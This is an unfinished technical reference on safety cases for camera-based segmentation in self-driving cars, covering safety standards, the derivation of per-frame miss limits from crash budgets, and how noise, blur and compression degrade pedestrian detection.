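# Safety cases for camera-based segmentation in autonomous vehicles when images are degraded

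## Background on segmentation, degraded images and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear and railway engineers have written safety cases for decades, and developers of self-driving cars now write them too, including for the software that interprets camera images. Part of that software is the segmenter, a neural network that assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. This task is called semantic segmentation. Segmenters make more mistakes when noise, blur or heavy compression has reduced the quality of the image before it reaches the network. This loss of quality is called image degradation, and its strength is called severity.

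The people most exposed to those mistakes are vulnerable road users, meaning anyone not protected by a vehicle's shell, such as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. Some of them are also rare in the images that developers use for training and testing, so a network can score well overall and still do badly on, for example, a child on a scooter at dusk. In the safety case, developers have to either rule out this weakness or state that they can't.

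### What a segmenter produces and how a car uses it

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. The segmenter computes a score for each class at every pixel and labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. Images in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of labelled street images from mostly German cities, are 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so each one yields about two million labels. *AD-SAM* (2025), which adapts a general-purpose segmentation network to driving, lists what such labels cover: road surfaces, vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, traffic infrastructure and vegetation.

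The planner, the software that picks the car's path and speed, needs something simpler than two million labels, above all the free space, which is the area the car can drive into. *VOLA* (2026), a method for predicting how drivable each part of a scene is, shows how to get free space from class labels. For scoring, it sorts the Cityscapes classes into three groups. Road is on-road. Sidewalk, parking, rail track, terrain and other ground are off-road, where the car might go in an emergency. Nearly everything else, including all people and vehicles, is non-drivable.

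With that grouping, some wrong labels are far worse than others. If the segmenter labels a pedestrian as a pole, the planner still has an obstacle to avoid, but it doesn't account for the pedestrian stepping off the kerb. If the segmenter labels the same pedestrian as road, the planner treats the space the pedestrian occupies as free to drive through.

The planner also needs the three-dimensional positions of people and other obstacles, and labels alone don't contain distance. Cars get distance from stereo cameras, radar, lidar (which uses laser pulses), or additional networks that estimate depth. Other sensors can also find free space, and the survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists methods that use a single camera, stereo pairs, colour images with depth, lidar or several radars. A car may therefore have a second estimate of free space to compare with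 the segmenter's, and a safety case should state whether it relies on one. Most of the listed methods were developed around KITTI Road, a benchmark of a few hundred daytime images from around Karlsruhe, which provides little support for claims about rain or darkness.

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, one per object, each with a class and a confidence value. A segmenter outlines objects and also handles surfaces such as road and grass, which boxes do not fit. It does not separate individuals, so five children standing close together come out as one patch of person pixels.

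To test a detector, an engineer can check which pedestrians in an image got a box, after settling how closely a box must fit. A segmenter labels pixels instead, so the engineer must decide how much of a person, such as half the pixels or a tenth, needs the right label before that person counts as recognised. The per-frame miss rate, the share of single images in which a road user who should be recognised is not, depends on that choice.

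### IoU and mIoU

Researchers usually score segmenters by intersection over union (IoU). For one class, it is the overlap between the pixels that the network gave that class and the pixels that truly belong to it, divided by the union of the two sets:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) counts the pixels of the class that the network labelled correctly, FP (false positives) the pixels that it wrongly gave to the class, and FN (false negatives) the pixels of the class that it gave to something else. The mean over all K classes is the mIoU:

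mIoU = (IoU₁ + IoU₂ + … + IoU_K) / K

In an example image of ten pixels, six are road, two are car and two are person. The network labels nine correctly and mislabels one person pixel as road.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The mIoU is (0.86 + 1.00 + 0.50) / 3, or about 0.79. If the network had labelled the lost pixel as car instead of road, the mIoU would be lower, about 0.72, even though that error is safer, because a planner steers around cars and drives on road. The section on metrics discusses what to measure instead. Benchmarks such as Cityscapes add up the three counts over all test images before dividing, so one published mIoU summarises the results for hundreds of street scenes and all the people in them.

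### From the lens to the network

Light from the scene passes through the windshield, if the camera is behind it, and then through the lens to the sensor. The sensor is a chip that collects light for a fraction of a second and turns the amount at each point into a number. An image signal processor makes a colour picture from these numbers by filling in missing colours, suppressing noise, sharpening edges and adjusting brightness. In many designs, an encoder then compresses the picture to fit the car's data links or a disk, and a decoder later unpacks it. The picture is often resized before it reaches the segmenter.

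Dirt or raindrops on the windshield or lens can blur an image, as can poor focus or movement of the car or a pedestrian during the exposure. Noise arises at the sensor because photons arrive at random and the electronics add errors, and it is worst in the dark. Compression loss occurs at the encoder, which discards fine detail to reduce the amount of data.

The stages also affect one another. At night the camera may lengthen the exposure, which adds motion blur, and amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise. Noise suppression can then smooth away the faint texture of a dark coat, and an encoder limited to a fixed amount of data uses some of it to encode the remaining noise. Tests that apply one degradation at a time to a sharp daylight photograph miss these combinations.

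All of this can happen while every component works as designed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives two examples in the introduction to one of its car safety standards. The optical properties of the windshield can affect the safety of a camera, and so can where a sensor is mounted, since vibration can make its output noisy.

### Safety cases and how to draw them

Safety cases are usually set out in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering association, publishes the rules for GSN. Its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) describes an argument as a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim. Smaller claims support each larger claim, and evidence supports the smallest ones.

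A small argument about blur could look like this:

- **Goal G1:** The segmenter is acceptably safe for pedestrians when the image is blurred.
  - **Context C1:** City streets, up to 50 km/h, by day and by night, no snow.
  - **Strategy S1:** Argue separately about blur up to an agreed severity and blur beyond it.
    - **Justification J1:** Beyond this severity the segmenter no longer meets the limit on misses.
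    - **Goal G2:** Up to the agreed severity, the per-frame miss rate for pedestrians stays below the limit.
      - **Assumption A1:** The artificial blur in the test images resembles the blur that the camera produces on the road.
      - **Solution Sn1:** Report of tests on blurred, labelled images.
    - **Goal G3:** Beyond the agreed severity, the car detects the blur and slows down in time.
      - **Solution Sn2:** Report of trials on a test track.

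Context C1 roughly describes an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. The claim holds only under those conditions. C1 includes nights, and evidence from dry summer afternoons does not support the claim for them. If the developer later adds snow to the ODD, they need to review the whole argument.

GSN gives each kind of element its own shape:

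| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, in a full sentence |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below add up to the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The scope or the definitions behind a claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves without support |
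| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or for a way of arguing |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form loops, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element to which the author attached them, but a justification applies only to that element. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a claim that the author has not yet developed. A reviewer can sensibly start with the diamonds and assumptions, because the author has openly left these unsupported.

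SCSC states that GSN documents what an author asserts, and that using it does not make the argument true. In the example, the author asserts that G2 and G3 together are enough for G1. Suppose the limit in G2 is 2% and the test images contain 10,000 appearances of pedestrians, three of them of wheelchair users. The segmenter misses those three and 150 of the others, a miss rate of 1.53%. The report Sn1 is then correct and G2 is true, but G1 is false for anyone in a wheelchair. The diagram does not prevent this error, but it shows reviewers the word "pedestrians", so they can ask whom it includes.

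### Three standards for road vehicles

**ISO 26262** covers faults, such as a failing sensor chip, corrupted memory or a bug in the image processor's software. Engineers identify the hazards a fault could cause and assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. In ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), these levels run from A to D, and D has the most stringent requirements. The series offers little help when a working camera delivers a blurred picture, because the draft scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well the electronics perform when nothing is broken.

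**ISO 21448** covers danger that arises without a fault, which it calls safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes, and says such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. Developers have to find the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and set criteria for how much risk may remain. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the aim as reducing the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

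**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, extends the other two to artificial intelligence, chiefly machine learning. (ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.) ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) calls for each project to build its own assurance argument, and gives guidance on deriving safety requirements for the network, datasets, testing and measures during operation. It omits detailed product requirements because ISO considers the uses of AI too varied and the technology too fast-moving.

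A stuck row of pixels falls under ISO 26262, and motion blur at dusk from a camera that is working correctly falls under ISO 21448. If the segmenter misses a cyclist because its training images contained hardly any blurred cyclists, ISO/PAS 8800 gives guidance on the data. In practice, a single missed cyclist can involve all three standards.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a permitted miss rate for blurred images. ISO also excludes the details of particular methods from the document, and gives deep neural networks, which practically every current segmenter uses, as an example. In *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, slides from a software vendor's webinar, Mickle and Nelson illustrate a requirement that a project might write for itself: the probability of two consecutive misses of a nearby pedestrian should be below one in a million per hour of driving. They add a requirement to show that the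 data contain sufficiently different types of pedestrian. This second requirement is easy to skip, but without it, meeting the first would show little about how reliably the system detects children or wheelchair users.

By late 2026 ISO had not replaced any of the three, so a safety case for a segmenter still has to use the editions of 2018, 2022 and 2024. Work on successors was under way. For the third edition of ISO 26262, the comment period on a working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* closed on March 3, 2026. Study of a working draft for the second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* began on July 3. ISO/PAS 8800 looks set to grow into a series of standards, since on October 7 ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements for any AI technology.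 More detailed requirements for machine learning would come in later parts. The German standards body, DIN, has also listed a technical report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, as a project begun on June 2.

### The problem

Safety engineers usually check a component against a written specification, but a segmenter has none in the ordinary sense. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a person, so developers train the network on labelled examples instead. Its errors also depend on the image, unlike the failures of a chip that wears out at a random moment. A smear on the windshield stays there from frame to frame, so a pedestrian whom the segmenter misses in one frame is likely to be missed in the next. The score that developers publish is an average over pixels, classes and scenes, usually clean ones. Separate scores for each class help only partly, because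 a class can combine different groups of people. Cityscapes has classes for persons and riders but none for children or wheelchair users, so even an accurate score for "person" doesn't show how well the segmenter recognizes these two groups, especially when the image is dark, blurred or compressed.

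## Deriving a limit on missed road users from a limit on crashes

Safety goals for a car concern crashes, but tests of a segmenter count errors in single images, so an engineer specifying the segmenter has to derive a limit on those errors from the limit on crashes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found that safety cases for self-driving cars left this step out. One earlier template gave two sample claims, a maximum of 89 crashes per million miles and a detector that identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but no argument connecting them. Salay and colleagues proposed a template for that argument, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), which they drew in GSN.

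### Four steps from crashes to frames

ISCaP starts from a limit on the probability that, in a randomly chosen frame of driving, the car is crashing because of a perception error. A frame is one reading of the sensor, such as one camera image. The limit assumes that the rest of the car works as designed, so a broken camera needs a separate safety argument.

**Split crashes by hazardous scenario.** In a hazardous scenario, a wrong move by the car leads to a crash. Turning left in front of oncoming traffic is an example. Each scenario gets part of the total, which makes the limit a risk budget:

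total limit ≥ limit for scenario 1 + limit for scenario 2 + … + limit for everything else

The last term covers scenarios that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating it from a US catalogue of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. However, the catalogue describes crashes by human drivers, and software may crash in situations that people handle easily.

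**Factor each scenario.** The risk from one scenario is a product:

crash risk = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The misperception rate is the probability that a dangerous sequence of perception errors, called a misperception pattern, occurs during the scenario. The crash rate is the probability that a crash follows the pattern. The developer must also show that the pattern is complete, meaning that perception errors can't cause a crash in the scenario unless the pattern occurs.

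**Split the misperception rate by condition.** Some circumstances make perception errors likelier without themselves changing how the car drives. ISCaP calls them perception-only conditions. Blur and low light are examples, and so are the shape, colour and size of the object, which means that "the pedestrian uses a wheelchair" can be a condition too. The conditions must not overlap, and a "nominal" condition takes in everything that the others leave over. Then:

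misperception rate = sum over conditions of (share of the condition × misperception rate in it)

**Linking single frames to sequences.** A test on labelled images gives a miss rate per frame, but the misperception rate applies to sequences of frames. The developer needs a formula to convert the first rate into the second. This formula causes most of the difficulties in this section, and it may differ between conditions.

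A developer can work down through these steps, from a crash limit to a requirement for the network, or up through them, from test results to an estimate of crashes. Salay and colleagues worked upwards in their case study.

### The case study: a stopped car at 40 km/h

The case study uses PointPillars, a network that detects cars, pedestrians and cyclists in lidar data at ten frames per second. In the scenario, a self-driving car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car in its lane and brakes comfortably, at 2.01 m/s², to stop four metres short. It has to start braking about 35 metres away and needs 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames, to stop.

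If the detector loses the stopped car during those 55 frames, the planner may treat the road as free and accelerate. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car. A calculation from their figures supports this. At that point the approaching car has slowed to about 29 km/h. If it accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 34 km/h with 15.5 metres left, almost exactly the distance it needs to stop at its emergency braking rate of 2.86 m/s².

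At ten frames per second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames. A software tracker between the detector and the planner follows objects from frame to frame and drops an object only after the detector misses it nine times in a row. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times before a crash can happen. The misperception pattern is 14 or more misses within the 55 frames, consecutive or not.

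Some sequences that fit the pattern are harmless. For example, two separate runs of nine misses add up to 18, but the tracker bridges nearly all of them. Salay and colleagues did not work out how many such sequences there are and set the crash rate to 1, the most cautious value. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) gives an idea of how cautious this is. It simulated attacks on a highway that made the vehicle ahead disappear from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the simulation runs ended in a collision. The count of 14 misses, however, assumes that braking resumes as soon as the detector finds the car again. In the simulation, the controller treated the returning vehicle as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. With a slower controller like this, fewer than 14 misses would be enough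 to cause a crash.

To estimate exposure, Salay and colleagues assume that there is an intersection every 500 metres and a stopped car at each one. The autonomous vehicle travels 1.11 metres per frame, so the fraction of all frames that are the last in an approach to a stopped car is 1.11 / 500 = 0.0022.

They use two perception-only conditions, nominal scenes and crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres. The test frames come from the KITTI recordings, made in clear summer daylight, and the only error that counts is a miss of the car directly ahead. To each measured miss rate they add a margin for the limited number of test frames. They then treat the misses as independent, like tosses of a weighted coin, and get the probability of the pattern from the binomial formula:

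P(14 or more misses) = Σ C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

Here p is the per-frame miss rate and C(55, k) is the number of ways to place k misses among 55 frames.

| | Nominal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Margin (99% confidence) | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of the pattern | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
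| Share of scenes, upper bound | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution (last two rows multiplied) | 0.0000112 | 0.0000886 |

The contributions add up to 0.0000998, or about one dangerous pattern in 10,000 approaches. Multiplying this by the exposure of 0.0022 and the crash rate of 1 gives 2.2 in 10 million.

That probability is small, but it applies to a single frame. The car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the bound allows a crash about every 125 hours, or every 5,000 kilometres. The assumptions behind it are cautious, and Salay and colleagues do not call the result acceptable, but a reviewer should always check whether such a probability is per frame, per hour or per kilometre.

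Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of driving but contribute 89% of the calculated risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them. It missed the car ahead in three of 67 crowded frames and in 77 of 1,479 nominal ones. Crowded scenes contribute more because their margin is larger, as there are so few crowded frames. Without margins, the formula gives about 1 in 10 million for crowded scenes and 6 in 10 million for nominal ones. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured rate, the final result would drop from 2.2 to about 0.25 in 10 million. The case study therefore shows that the test data has too few crowded frames, and it provides no evidence that crowds are dangerous. The same will happen with any rare condition or rare group of people, and a later section covers how many examples they need.

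### The running example: a pedestrian and a camera

The same calculation works for a segmenter, with a pedestrian in place of the stopped car. The rest of this reference uses the following example:

- The car drives at 40 km/h, takes ten camera images per second and has the brakes and tracker of the case study.
- A pedestrian stands in the lane, visible during the whole approach of 55 frames.
- The segmenter misses the pedestrian in a frame if it labels less than half of the pedestrian's visible pixels as person.
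- The misperception pattern is again 14 or more misses in 55 frames, and the crash rate is 1.
- The car meets such a pedestrian every 10 kilometres.
- The risk budget allows this scenario one crash per 100 million kilometres.

The last two figures are assumptions for illustration. A real project would take them from traffic data and the safety case for the whole vehicle. A pedestrian who steps out late is a separate scenario, in which a much shorter pattern of misses leads to a crash. If someone appears 25 metres ahead, four misses at the start are enough, because the car needs almost 22 metres to stop under emergency braking and the tracker has no earlier detections of that person to fill the gap.

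Working downwards, one crash per 100 million kilometres and one pedestrian per 10 kilometres leave room for the pattern in 1 of 10 million approaches. The binomial formula then gives the per-frame limit:

| Per-frame miss rate | Probability of the pattern, about |
|---|---|
| 0.045 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.067 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 0.15 | 1 in 34 |
| 0.20 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.30 | 4 in 5 |

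The limit is a miss rate of about 4.5%. Tolerating a hundred times as many crashes would raise it only to 6.6%. The limit changes so little because the derivation assumes that misses are independent.

The table also shows the effect of degraded images. If blur raises the miss rate to 0.30, the pattern occurs in about 0.8 of the approaches made in blur. If 1% of all approaches happen in such blur, they add about 0.008 to the misperception rate, some 80,000 times the budget. Even if the segmenter never missed anyone in sharp images, the car could meet pedestrians in such blur only once in about 8 million approaches without exceeding the budget. The developer therefore has to improve the segmenter on blurred images or make the car drive differently when they occur.

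An average miss rate hides this. If the miss rate is 4.5% in sharp images and 30% in the 1% that are blurred, the overall rate is 4.8%. Putting 4.8% into the formula gives about 2 in 10 million, close to the budget, instead of 8 in 1,000.

The relevant share is each condition's share of approaches to pedestrians, which can differ from its share of driving time. If windshields are dirtiest in winter and more people walk in the dark then, blur and pedestrians coincide more often than one would expect from the yearly figures. ISCaP allows for this by using the share of each condition within the scenario. Salay and colleagues mention poor visibility in rain, which is more likely when the road is also slippery.

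Detection rates can differ widely between conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a current camera detector on BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images, and split the results by weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of the people over all images, 58% on rainy nights, and 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. These rates include distant and half-hidden people, so they can't be used directly in the running example, where the pedestrian is in plain view and at most 35 metres away. The pooled rate is still a poor guide to detection in fog, though 22 people are too few to estimate the fog rate precisely.

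When a condition is a group of people, weighting it by its share can hide a high risk to that group. Suppose that wheelchair users are 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians in the example and that the segmenter misses them in 9.5% of frames. The pattern then occurs in about 1 of 2,000 approaches to a wheelchair user. Because these approaches are rare, they use only half of the budget, and the total can still meet the limit. But each wheelchair user in the lane faces 5,000 times the risk that the budget allows on average. ISCaP's arithmetic does not rule this out, so the developer has to apply the limit to every group separately, as well as to the sum.

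### When one miss leads to the next

The binomial formula assumes that misses in different frames are independent. Misses caused by sensor noise come close to this, because the noise changes from frame to frame. The assumption fails for causes that last through the 5.5-second approach, such as a smear on the windshield, a dark coat against a dark hedge or an unfamiliar wheelchair.

Salay and colleagues consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it. They propose separate linking formulas for the two. Herd and colleagues also warn that misses may cluster, for example around people in dark clothing at night.

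Suppose the segmenter misses 1% of pedestrians in every frame, for some lasting reason, and misses each of the other 99% in about 3.5% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The overall per-frame miss rate is 4.5%, which equals the limit. But the 1% produce the pattern every time, so its probability is 1 in 100 instead of the 1 in 10 million it would be if all misses were independent. If all misses had lasting causes, the probability would be 4.5%, the same as the miss rate. A test that reports only the share of missed frames gives the same result in all three cases.

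Misses can come in long runs. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a vehicle directly ahead that the perception system missed for 38 frames in nuScenes, another collection of driving recordings. If misses were independent, a run this long would occur less than once in 200 billion tries, even with a miss rate of 50%. One case doesn't show how common such runs are, but it is hard to reconcile with independence. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the duration of the gaps in detection affected the number of collisions much more than the overall frequency of detection did. A car that often lost the vehicle ahead could still avoid hitting it if each gap was short.

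Dependence does not always make the result worse. At a miss rate of about 20%, the binomial formula also gives a probability of about 20%, the same as complete dependence. Above that rate, independent misses are the worse case, since nearly every approach includes 14 of them. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025) reported a miss rate in this range in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. They applied ISCaP to a camera detector and a stopped car, with blur, contrast, brightness and weather among the conditions. The miss rate was still 0.23 after they excluded two groups of conditions in which the detector was unreliable. They described the pattern of 9 + 5 misses but multiplied the 0.23 directly by the exposure of 0.0022, which gave 5.1 in 10,000 per frame. This amounts to assuming complete dependence, which is less cautious here than assuming independence, because the binomial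 formula would have given 0.40 instead of 0.23. With either figure, the bound permits a crash every kilometre or two, so it can't support a claim of safety.

If misses have lasting causes, the developer has to count approaches to different pedestrians, because 55 frames of the same person are closer to one observation than to 55. Patel and Jung (2026) faced the same counting problem in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, although they studied a different error, false detections of cars by lidar. KITTI and nuScenes were large enough to test a limit of 1% when they counted frames, but neither was when they counted whole recordings. The 3,769 KITTI frames they used came from only 45 drives. The test frames of the stopped-car study also come from KITTI, and its margins treat every frame as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

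### Two other ways to set the limit

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the rule that the vehicle must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives requirements for a camera-based detector by engineering judgement. At 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or close to it. It may miss each pedestrian in at most one of five frames, and their positions must be correct to within 50 centimetres. The 50 metres are intended to be the comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h, but at the paper's assumed braking rate of 20 km/h per second, the car would stop in about 25 metres. The remaining distance of about 25 metres gives the system 1.5 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and decide to brake.

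Gauerhof and colleagues wrote the one-in-five rule for each object in a sequence of images. In the running example, it would allow 11 misses in 55 frames. The dangerous pattern requires at least 14, so it can't occur in any approach that meets the rule, however the misses cluster. As a limit on the average miss rate, the rule would be lax compared with 4.5%, because at a miss rate of 20% the dangerous pattern occurs in one of five approaches. The rule also doesn't state in what fraction of approaches the detector may break it, and Gauerhof and colleagues had no means of testing it.

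ISCaP has no counterpart to Gauerhof and colleagues' requirements for data. The images must cover the pedestrians, weather and light of the ODD, partly hidden people, and the effects of wear such as a scratched lens. When they checked a public dataset, JAAD, against these requirements, they found children but no people with disabilities, no fog and no worn lenses. They also found that errors depend heavily on how large a person appears. The miss rate for fully visible pedestrians, averaged over several detector settings, was 8% for those 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. As the vehicle approaches, a child stays in the smaller range for longer than an adult, so a single miss rate for all pedestrians will tend to understate the rate for children.

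A derivation from aviation is much closer to ISCaP. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) considers a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Under the safety assessment, the system may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. It processes 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. Pai uses the binomial formula to find that the miss rate per image can be at most 0.124, and sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000.

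Pai lets the engineer choose the number of images needed for confirmation together with the miss rate. The same is possible for a car, where a tracker with a longer memory would tolerate more misses but would also cause braking for people who have already left. However, Pai has no equivalent of perception-only conditions and leaves robustness to degraded images for future work.

Pai is also more explicit about dependence than Salay and colleagues. Successive images of a sign resemble each other, and the network always gives the same answer to the same image, so the misses are not independent. Pai argues that engineers may still use the binomial formula to set requirements, but not to verify them. Pai reasons that random behaviour lies between a perfect network and one that always fails, and that a network that meets the requirements will also meet the safety objective.

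Meeting the per-image requirement alone does not ensure that the system meets the objective. Consider a network that finds 90% of signs in every image where they appear and never finds the other 10%, perhaps because they are faded. Its per-image miss rate is 0.1, as required, but the system fails at one sign in ten, 500 times as often as the objective allows. Pai's list also limits the failures per taxi operation directly, and this network would not meet that requirement. The safety claim depends on that requirement, and the developer has to test it on real sequences.

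For the running example, the main requirement should therefore be that the segmenter misses the pedestrian 14 or more times in at most 1 of 10 million approaches. This should hold for each group of pedestrians separately, and blurred, noisy and compressed images must be weighted by the share of approaches in which they occur. The per-frame limit of 4.5% remains useful as a first check because it needs only single labelled images. A segmenter that far exceeds this limit is very unlikely to meet the main requirement, but one that stays below it may still fail if its misses are concentrated on the same people.

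## Deciding which degradations to cover and how severe

The limit on missed pedestrians applies to every kind of image the camera delivers within the ODD. If the developer's list omits a degradation, the calculation treats the affected images as nominal and assigns them the miss rate of sharp images. The developer therefore needs to make the list as complete as possible and specify, for each degradation, the maximum severity at which the segmenter has to work.

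### Making the list

Chemical engineers use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the 1970s, to look for weak points in a plant. They combine each quantity that describes a part of the plant, such as the flow in a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, they discuss what it could mean and what would result.

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, applied the method to computer vision. In their model, light leaves its sources, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches the observer, which consists of optics, a sensor and electronics. An algorithm then interprets the data. Any loss of information along the way counts as a hazard. Here are some combinations, adapted to driving:

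| Part | Guide word | Deviation | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Temporal periodic | The light flickers | Street lamps look bright in one frame and dim in the next |
| Medium | Less | The medium is less transparent | Fog hides a pedestrian |
| Object | No | A surface reflects no light | A pedestrian wears a black coat at night |
| Object | Faster | An object moves faster than expected | A cyclist smears during the exposure |
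| Observer | Other than | The lens focuses at the wrong distance | The whole street is blurred |

Zendel and colleagues paired each of 52 parameters with each of 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. Several people worked through each part and compared their results, and after a year they had a checklist of 947 entries. A tester can use it to find which hazards are missing from a set of images. *WildDash*, a benchmark for segmenting street scenes, marks the hazards in each test image so that researchers can score a segmenter on each hazard separately.

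Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, start from the camera instead. They build on Li, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, who identified 30 noise factors. A noise factor is anything that disturbs the camera's output, from a misaligned lens to an unstable power supply. Shahbeigi and colleagues keep the factors that change the brightness or position of pixels and give each one two or three states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable for the network, or bad enough to impair detection. For each of five groups of factors, a table then lists the possible combinations of states:

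| Group | Examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between units | Misalignment, lens shape | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, vibrating mount | 36 |
| Usage | Scratches, obstructions, contaminants | 108 |
| Environment | Low light, extreme temperature | 12 |
| System interactions | Windshield distortion, electromagnetic interference | 24 |

In this approach, called situation coverage, each combination becomes a condition attached to a performance requirement. For example, Gauerhof and colleagues require the detector to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away. That requirement would have to hold with no degradation, with a slight scratch, and so on. A reviewer can then see which combinations the developer has not tested.

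The five tables have 252 rows, but each table combines factors from only one group. Low light is in one table and windshield distortion in another, so no row contains both. Combining all five tables would give about 81 million rows, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the choice of the most critical ones to future work. Their list of factors, which they present as an illustration, does not include motion blur or compression.

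### Why nobody can prove the list complete

According to *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016), HAZOP depends heavily on the analysts' skill, and there is no systematic way to adapt its guide words to a new field. The CV-HAZOP checklist has grown since its first version. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) counted 1,470 entries. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that the written ODD may not capture every possible scenario, so a list that fully covers the document can still miss something on the road. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to search for unknown unsafe scenarios as well as test the known ones.

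A safety case can still give evidence of a careful search by stating who searched and how, why they left out some degradations, and how they will extend the list when cars on the road encounter new ones. Comparing lists made in different ways also helps. For example, the guide word "faster" leads to motion blur, which is missing from the noise-factor table.

Reviewers should look closely at what the developer excluded. Hu and colleagues dropped all entries about timing because they tested single images. That made sense for their study, but in the running example the danger comes from misses that accumulate over 55 frames, so a safety case for that car has to keep flicker and other effects that occur over time.

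### The physics of noise and blur

If severity is a physical quantity, the developer can calculate it from the light, the speeds and the camera settings.

**Noise.** If a pixel detects N photons on average, the count varies between exposures by about √N, which engineers call shot noise. The electronics add read noise r, which does not depend on the light. Together they give:

signal-to-noise ratio = N / √(N + r²)

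Shot noise increases with light, but more slowly than the signal does. At 10,000 photons, shot noise is 1% of the signal. At 100 photons it is 10%, and a read noise equivalent to 5 photons raises the total to 11%. Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto (2020), in *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications*, point out that noise can dominate an image taken in low light.

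**Defocus.** A point that is out of focus turns into a disc. For a lens with an opening of diameter A, focused at distance s, a point at distance d produces a disc with a diameter in pixels of about

F × A × |1/d − 1/s|

F is the focal length in pixels, which is the ordinary focal length divided by the width of one pixel. Suppose F is 2,000 pixels and A is 4 millimetres. If the lens is focused far away, the disc for a pedestrian at 20 metres is 0.4 pixels wide. If heat moves the focus to 2 metres, the disc grows to 3.6 pixels.

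**Motion blur.** A pedestrian crossing the road at speed v moves a distance of v × t during an exposure of length t. In the image this becomes

motion blur = F × v × t / d

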